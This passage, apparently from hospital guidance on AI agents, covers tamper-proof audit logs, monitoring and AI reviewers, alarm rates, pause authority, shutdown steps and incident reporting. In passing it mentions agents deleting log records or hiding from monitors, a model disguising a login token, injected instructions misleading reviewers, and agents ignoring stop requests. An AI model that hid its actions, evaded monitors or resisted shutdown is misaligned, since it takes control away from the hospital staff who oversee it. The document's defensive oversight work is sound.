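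A successful deletion test doesn't prove that the data are gone. *GateMem* checks whether an agent can still reveal a deleted detail, but does not certify that the detail is gone from every database, index, cache and summary. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) finds that, for agents that run for long periods, nobody can yet certify that an entry has been physically erased or that data derived from it have been cleaned up. The hospital should inspect the data stores as well as question the agent, and prefer products that can rebuild their indexes and summaries from approved sources.

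If staff delete everything at once, including the false address and the letter it came from, nobody can investigate who sent the letter or which requests the address affected. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep certain security documentation for six years, many US states set their own retention periods for medical records, and a lawsuit or official investigation can oblige a hospital to preserve anything relevant. European law limits how long organisations can keep personal data, but allows them to keep data needed for legal duties and claims.

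Staff should take an item out of use immediately and decide separately when to destroy it. They can copy the false address to an evidence store that no agent can search, along with the date, its source and the name of the person who removed it. The originals of the 14 letters are in the charts, so staff can delete the copies and keep only a list of fingerprints and chart references. The duplicate note should stay in the record, marked as an error, because a clinician may already have acted on it.

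Restoring a backup can undo this cleanup. If the agent's machine fails a month later and staff restore an old copy, the false address will return with it. The hospital can keep a list of removed items and check every restored copy against it before the agent starts work.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The audit depends on a log that the agent can't change. An agent that can edit its log could delete the record of a mistake, either by following an injected instruction or during ordinary file cleanup. Some messages on the German wiki were about hiding from human monitors, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent will leave incriminating entries in place.

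The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either. A full log contains the text of every letter the agent has opened, including the one with the false address. If the agent can search the log for help with a new request, it may find that text again after staff have removed it from memory. It could also see the details of every patient it had handled, which would defeat the limit of one patient per token.

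The program that runs the tool calls should send each log entry immediately to a separate machine, through an account that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The people who manage the agent shouldn't manage that machine. Each entry can include a fingerprint (hash) of the one before, so a missing or altered entry breaks the chain. Someone who controlled the log machine could alter entries and recalculate the whole chain, so a copy of the latest fingerprint should be stored elsewhere every day.

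The EHR's own log provides an independent check on the agent's records. If the agent's program recorded 2,400 calls to the EHR in a day and the EHR recorded 2,412 from the same account, somebody has to find out what the other 12 were. They may be harmless retries, or someone else may be using the agent's credentials.

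## Monitoring agents, stopping them and reporting incidents

A log that the agent can't alter is useful only if its entries let staff work out what happened. If an insurer reports that a knee scan request arrived with another patient's psychiatric history attached, as in the earlier example, staff need to know which tool call fetched the history, what the agent had read just before and who approved the request. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants each entry to cover the action, the data, the goal or event that triggered the action, the person who authorised the agent and, where the product allows, the model's reasoning. The prior-authorisation agent's entries could have these fields.

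| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 10:42:07, call 7 of 13 for request 4127 |
| Agent | Its own identity and the machine it ran on |
| Authority | The doctor's order that started the job; the manager who authorised the agent to run |
| Patient | The record number in the request and the record number in the call |
| Tool and inputs | Document search, "psychiatric", all dates |
| Data touched | The identifier and version of each document, and whether the agent read, changed or sent it |
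| Versions | The model's dated name, the prompt and the program |
| Result | The EHR's reply, including refusals and errors |
| Approval | For a sent request: the nurse, the time and a fingerprint of the exact form and attachments |

If the two patient numbers differ, the agent opened the wrong chart, and its earlier calls may show why. If they match, someone probably filed the history in the wrong chart before the agent opened it, and changing the agent won't fix the hospital's filing problem.

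The council also wants hospitals to keep every deployed version of the model, its settings and its prompts, so that investigators can reproduce its behaviour. A hospital that rents a commercial model can keep the prompts and settings but not the model. It can rerun the knee scan request only until the supplier withdraws that version, so the log has to record the model's original output.

### Joining the agent's log to the health record's

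The agent's program and the EHR both record each call. The simplest way to match the two records is with a shared identifier, which FHIR lets a program attach to each call in a field named X-Request-Id. If the EHR doesn't save that field, a script can match calls by account, patient and time, provided the two clocks agree to within a second or so.

| What the script finds | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
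| A call in the EHR's log only | Someone else is using the agent's credentials, or the program failed to log the call |
| A call in the agent's log only | The call never reached the EHR, or the program logged something that didn't happen |
| The same call with different contents | The agent asked for one document and the EHR returned 40, or one log is wrong |
| A "sent" entry with no confirmation number from the insurer | The submission failed |

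Some EHRs log a search without listing the records it returned. The hospital should check whether its own EHR lists them before it relies on matching the agent's log against the EHR's, because that list could be the only independent record of whose data the agent saw.

Staff can't use the agent's own summary in place of these logs, because the summary can describe a check that the agent never made. The model's written reasoning can point staff to a problem, as when OpenAI's model wrote that it was disguising a login token, but an innocent explanation doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Alarms should therefore depend mainly on what the agent does.

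### Rules, unusual behaviour and AI reviewers

Fixed rules check facts and can raise an alarm when the agent asks for a chart that has no open request, tries again after a refusal, uses a decoy password or runs under a model version that the hospital hasn't approved. These alarms are rarely false, but each rule covers only a problem that somebody thought of.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour compares what the agent is doing with what it has done before. If a request normally takes about a dozen calls, one that takes 60 is worth checking. The council suggests monitoring usage costs as well, since a higher bill may be the first sign that an agent is stuck in a loop. Comparing an agent with its past behaviour can reveal problems that nobody predicted. It also causes false alarms, such as when an insurer redesigns its form, and it will miss any misuse that was already under way when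 the software learned what was normal.

An AI reviewer is a second model that checks whether the agent's sequence of calls makes sense. It can flag a psychiatric history that doesn't belong in a knee scan request, a problem that would be hard to catch with a written rule. Like any second agent that reads the same faxes, it could be misled by the same injected instruction, so the hospital should let it hold requests for human review but never release them.

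These methods judge single actions or requests, but some failures are visible only across many. In one of the council's scenarios, the sensitivity of a model that detects sepsis falls from 0.85 to 0.60, so it would miss 40 out of 100 patients with sepsis instead of 15. No single result would look strange. Staff can catch this decline by comparing the model's results with patients' final diagnoses each month. For the prior-authorisation agent, they could track the share of requests that insurers reject and the share that nurses correct.

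### Why most alarms are false

The prior-authorisation agent makes about 3,600 calls a day, so a hospital with three similar agents has to monitor roughly 10,000 actions. Suppose that one of those is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- harmful actions caught: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 a day
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day
- chance that a given alarm is real: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

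Checking the false alarms takes more than eight hours of staff time a day, at five minutes each. The reviewer would see about 110 false alarms for each real one and would soon learn to dismiss alarms quickly. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

Hard limits stop some harmful actions outright and reduce the number of actions that need checking. If each access token opens only one patient's chart, the detector can ignore most of what the agent reads and concentrate on what it writes and sends. A narrower task also makes the agent's normal behaviour more regular, so the detector makes fewer mistakes. The figures below are illustrative.

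| Set-up | Actions checked per day | Harmful actions per day | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | False alarms per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector checks everything | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 100 | 111 |
| Hard limits block half of the harm and make 9,000 routine reads safe to ignore | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1% | 10 | 22 |
| The same limits, with narrower tasks | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 2 |

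Hard limits alone can make each alarm less likely to be real. If the limits blocked half of the harmful actions but the detector still checked all 10,000 actions, staff would see 222 false alarms for each harmful action caught. Patients would be safer, but staff would have even more reason to stop paying attention to the alarms.

Another option is to add a second check on the alarms, such as an AI reviewer. Suppose the reviewer dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. Staff would then have ten false alarms a day and could check them in under an hour. But the two stages together would catch 81% of harmful actions instead of 90%, and fewer still if the detector and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

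The hospital also has to decide which alarms stop the agent automatically. If each of the 100 false alarms paused an agent for five minutes, the pauses would add up to a full working day. Stopping the whole agent at once is justified if it breaks a fixed rule, for example by using a decoy password. An alarm about unusual behaviour should hold only the request that triggered it, so a false alarm would delay just one request.

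### Who may stop an agent

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a November talk by Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates safety problems in medical technology. He asked who has the authority to act when an AI device goes wrong. The article separates the decisions to override the device immediately, suspend it across a unit and bring it back into use.

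The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guidance on stopping agents is hard to follow as written. It calls for hospitals to be able to halt an agent mid-task, but it also requires the controls for pausing an agent to include "multi-party authorization for high-impact actions". If a nurse sees the agent opening the wrong charts at 2 a.m. and a second approver takes 20 minutes to answer the phone, an agent limited to ten charts a minute could open another 200 before it is stopped.

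Requiring two people makes sense because someone with a stolen login could otherwise stop every agent in the hospital at once, and stopping an agent that watches for sepsis could hurt patients. But the council doesn't define "high-impact", so the hospital can set the rule according to the harm each decision would do if it were wrong. Pausing the prior-authorisation agent for an hour by mistake delays about 38 requests, while leaving a faulty agent running for that hour could send 38 faulty requests that nobody can recall.

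| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Pause one agent that handles paperwork | Any trained member of staff, alone |
| Stop a clinical agent from ordering or sending, while its alerts continue | The clinician in charge of the unit, alone |
| Switch off a clinical agent completely | That clinician and the security lead, once staff have started manual checks |
| Stop every agent in the hospital | Two senior people on duty, or one if the other doesn't answer within five minutes |
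| Restart an agent, or delete evidence | The agent's manager, the security lead and a clinical lead together |

The pause button should act directly on the program that runs the agent's tool calls, because the model may not follow a message asking it to stop. The log should record who pressed the button, and managers should never punish someone for a pause that turned out to be unnecessary.

### The shutdown

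Different people can do several of these steps at the same time, but the agent has to stop first.

| Step | What staff do | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The program stops making tool calls and holds all pending actions for a person to review | Closing the agent's window, which may leave its program running |
| Revoke credentials | Disable the agent's EHR account, remove its public key and end its logins on insurers' sites | Removing the key alone, which only prevents new tokens |
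| Isolate | Cut the machine's network connections, including the one to the model | Switching the machine off, which erases its working memory |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the session, stored memory, pending actions, settings and logs; ask suppliers to keep theirs | Reinstalling the agent to get it working again |
| Identify affected patients | Search the logs from the time the fault could have begun | Searching only from the time of the alarm |
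| Switch to manual work | Clerks take over, with urgent requests first | Waiting until the investigation ends |

Pausing an agent can leave a task half done. If the agent has submitted a request but hasn't written the status note, a clerk who sees no note may submit the request again. The program should finish or reverse any change already under way when that is safe, and list the unfinished tasks for staff. Staff need this list urgently if the agent changes drug orders, because it may have cancelled the old order without entering the new one.

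Some EHRs accept a token until it expires, even after staff remove the key that obtained it. Disabling the agent's account stops the token from working if the EHR checks the account on every call, and the hospital can test this in advance.

To find the affected patients, staff need to know the earliest time the fault could have started. Suppose an update introduced it at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the alarm came at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. At 300 requests per eight-hour day, the agent handled about 825 requests before the alarm. A clinician should review the requests for urgent treatment first. If the agent mixed up charts, each faulty request affects both the patient who needed the scan and the patient whose history went to the insurer.

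Before an agent returns to service, the council requires staff to find and fix the root cause, repeat the original tests and add new ones based on data from the period of the incident. Clinicians must also check whether any patients need follow-up, and the hospital should reassess the agent's risk tier. Staff should also audit the agent's stored state, since a false entry in its memory could restart the problem.

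### Working without the agent

The council asks hospitals to estimate the effect of losing an AI system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Suppose a hospital's system handles 300 requests a day, and the hospital has kept two clerks who can handle 60 of them by hand. The other 240 would have to wait.

| Working time without the agent | Requests waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 |
| 1 day | 240 |
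| 3 days | 720 |
| 5 days | 1,200 |

If the agent then handled 400 requests a day instead of 300, it would need 12 working days to clear the backlog from a five-day stoppage, and nurses would spend an extra two and a half hours a day on approvals at 90 seconds each. The hospital can use these figures to decide how long a stoppage can last, perhaps two days, before it borrows staff from other departments.

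Clerks can't take over without knowing where each request stands, and that information may be on the machine that staff have just isolated. An hourly export of the queue to an ordinary shared folder would give them the patient, insurer, deadline and last completed step for each request. At worst, they would have to reconstruct an hour's work.

Other agents may depend on the one that has stopped. The council gives the example of a triage agent whose failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. In this hospital, a scheduling agent might book scans only after the insurer approves them. If nobody tells the scheduling staff that approvals have stopped arriving, they may not notice the empty slots until the following week.

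### A practice drill

The council wants a test of containment at least once a year, and discussion exercises that cover each of its six kinds of AI incident at least every two years. A discussion exercise is an easy way to find out that two people each expect the other to call the supplier, but it can't show whether the pause button works.

For a live drill, the organisers could create ten fictional patients and make the agent mix up their charts, with a block in place to stop anything from leaving the hospital. They tell the clinical lead in advance and choose a time when a pause won't delay urgent care. The person who usually handles incidents takes no part, so the drill also tests the deputy. The target times are suggestions.

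| Time after the alarm | Target | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Someone has paused the agent | No later tool calls appear in either log |
| 10 minutes | The agent has no working credentials | The EHR refuses its account and its last token |
| 15 minutes | The machine is isolated | It can't reach the EHR, the model or the internet |
| 30 minutes | Manual work has begun | A clerk has completed one request from the exported queue |
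| 60 minutes | Staff have saved the evidence and listed the affected patients | The list contains all ten fictional patients |
| 2 hours | The supplier and the privacy officer know | A named person at each has confirmed it |

At 300 requests a day, the agent starts about three requests in the first five minutes, but it would start about 38 if the pause took an hour. The patient list is the hardest target to meet and probably the most useful. If staff find only seven of the ten patients, their search has a gap that would have left patients uninformed in a real incident.

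The council's template divides the response among an incident commander, a clinical safety lead, an AI technical lead, a privacy lead, a legal lead, someone for communications and someone to deal with the supplier. In a small hospital, one person may hold three of these roles, which can work if each role has a deputy and the supplier's emergency number is on paper.

### Who must be told, and when

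A patient whose treatment may be wrong or late needs a call the same day. This clinical duty shouldn't wait for lawyers to decide whether the incident counts as a breach. As of early December 2026, the legal deadlines in the United States are longer.

| Recipient | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose data leaked | A breach under HIPAA | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
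| Department of Health and Human Services | The same | Within 60 days of discovery if the breach affects 500 people or more; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| News media | A breach affecting more than 500 residents of one state | Within 60 days of discovery |
| State authorities | Varies | Often shorter; California gives licensed hospitals 15 business days |
| Food and Drug Administration, the device's manufacturer or both | A medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
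| The AI supplier | The contract | Two hours is a sensible target |
| The owner of an outside system | The hospital's agent entered or changed it without permission | No general federal deadline; 24 hours is a sensible target |

HIPAA's 60-day notification period starts when the hospital discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The period could therefore start before anyone notices the breach if unread logs clearly show it. The hospital must presume that an improper disclosure is a breach unless it can show, in a written assessment, a low probability that the data was compromised. It may be able to show this if, for example, a patient's psychiatric history went to an insurer that is itself bound by HIPAA and the insurer confirms that it deleted the file.

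UK law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation set the same limit, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend it to 96 hours, so EU hospitals should check which limit applies.

A 2022 US law known as CIRCIA will also require organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the national cyber security agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The final rule was expected in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but it was delayed. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. CISA has meanwhile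 added more technical detail to its incident reporting form. A hospital that plans for the 72-hour deadline now won't have to rewrite its procedure later.

The owner of an outside system has the least legal protection and may be in the most danger, because only the hospital knows that its agent got in. The hospital's first notice to the owner should contain no patient data and should give the times, the addresses involved, what the agent did, what the hospital doesn't yet know and the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour. Staff should phone as well as email, and ask the national cyber security agency for help if they can't reach anyone. They should send the notice before the investigation ends and correct it as they learn more. OpenAI failed to do this for weeks in the Medicare case.

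### Reporting AI errors to ECRI

Legal notices seldom help other hospitals that use the same product. On 25 August, ECRI (2026) announced that its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, would also take reports of AI errors, malfunctions and near misses. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and share their findings with the sender. If they find a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

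The network covers operational as well as clinical use, so if a prior-authorisation agent attached the wrong chart, the error could probably be reported even if a nurse caught it. Reporting to ECRI doesn't replace any legally required report. According to Health Data Management, the network had begun receiving AI reports by November. ECRI also has a Food and Drug Administration contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and is looking for hospitals to take part.

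Before the announcement, ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because it counted people and not outputs. Voluntary reports can't show this either, because 50 reports about one product may mean that it is dangerous, or only that many hospitals use it. Voluntary reports are much better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

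The large share of unsure answers suggests that some errors go unreported because staff can't tell whether they have seen one. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends giving clinicians an easy way to report suspect AI output, separate from ordinary IT requests. A button beside the agent's draft could attach the request number, so a nurse would have to write only one sentence.

### Receiving reports from outside

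Outsiders, such as an AI developer whose agent has entered the patient portal, also need a way to contact the hospital. The hospital should publish a security email address and phone number on its website and in a file named security.txt, where researchers and their software look for such contacts. Someone has to watch the inbox at all hours. A small hospital can forward new messages to the on-call IT worker and give switchboard operators a short script for these calls.

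An open inbox is not enough without a route for urgent messages. As Information Age reports, Services Australia's staff opened OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon but began checking whether the weakness was real only on the Monday. A hospital could use these rules:

- A person acknowledges every report within four hours, including at weekends.
- If a report contains evidence of access to a hospital system, the security lead hears of it within an hour, before anyone has confirmed it.
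- If the system holds patient data or supports care, the privacy officer and the clinical safety lead hear of it at the same time.
- If nobody can confirm or rule out the report within four hours, the hospital restricts the system anyway, provided that patients can do without it.

The last rule will sometimes take a healthy web page offline, which does little harm if the page only shows visiting hours or statistics. It would be a poor rule for the EHR, where the security and clinical leads have to decide together whether to take the system offline.

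Many reports will be worthless. Some people run an automatic scanner on thousands of websites and then ask for money, and criminals can disguise a malicious attachment as a warning. Staff should open attachments only on an isolated machine and ask the sender for specifics, such as the time of access and a file name that only someone who had been inside the system would know. If the hospital uses an AI agent to sort the inbox, that agent should have no other tools, since a stranger can easily hide an instruction in a report.

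The hospital can test the whole reporting route with little effort. Every three months, someone from outside sends a realistic report late on a Friday evening, and the security lead notes when it reaches them. If it doesn't reach them until Monday morning, the hospital has learned of the delay through a test rather than a real intrusion.
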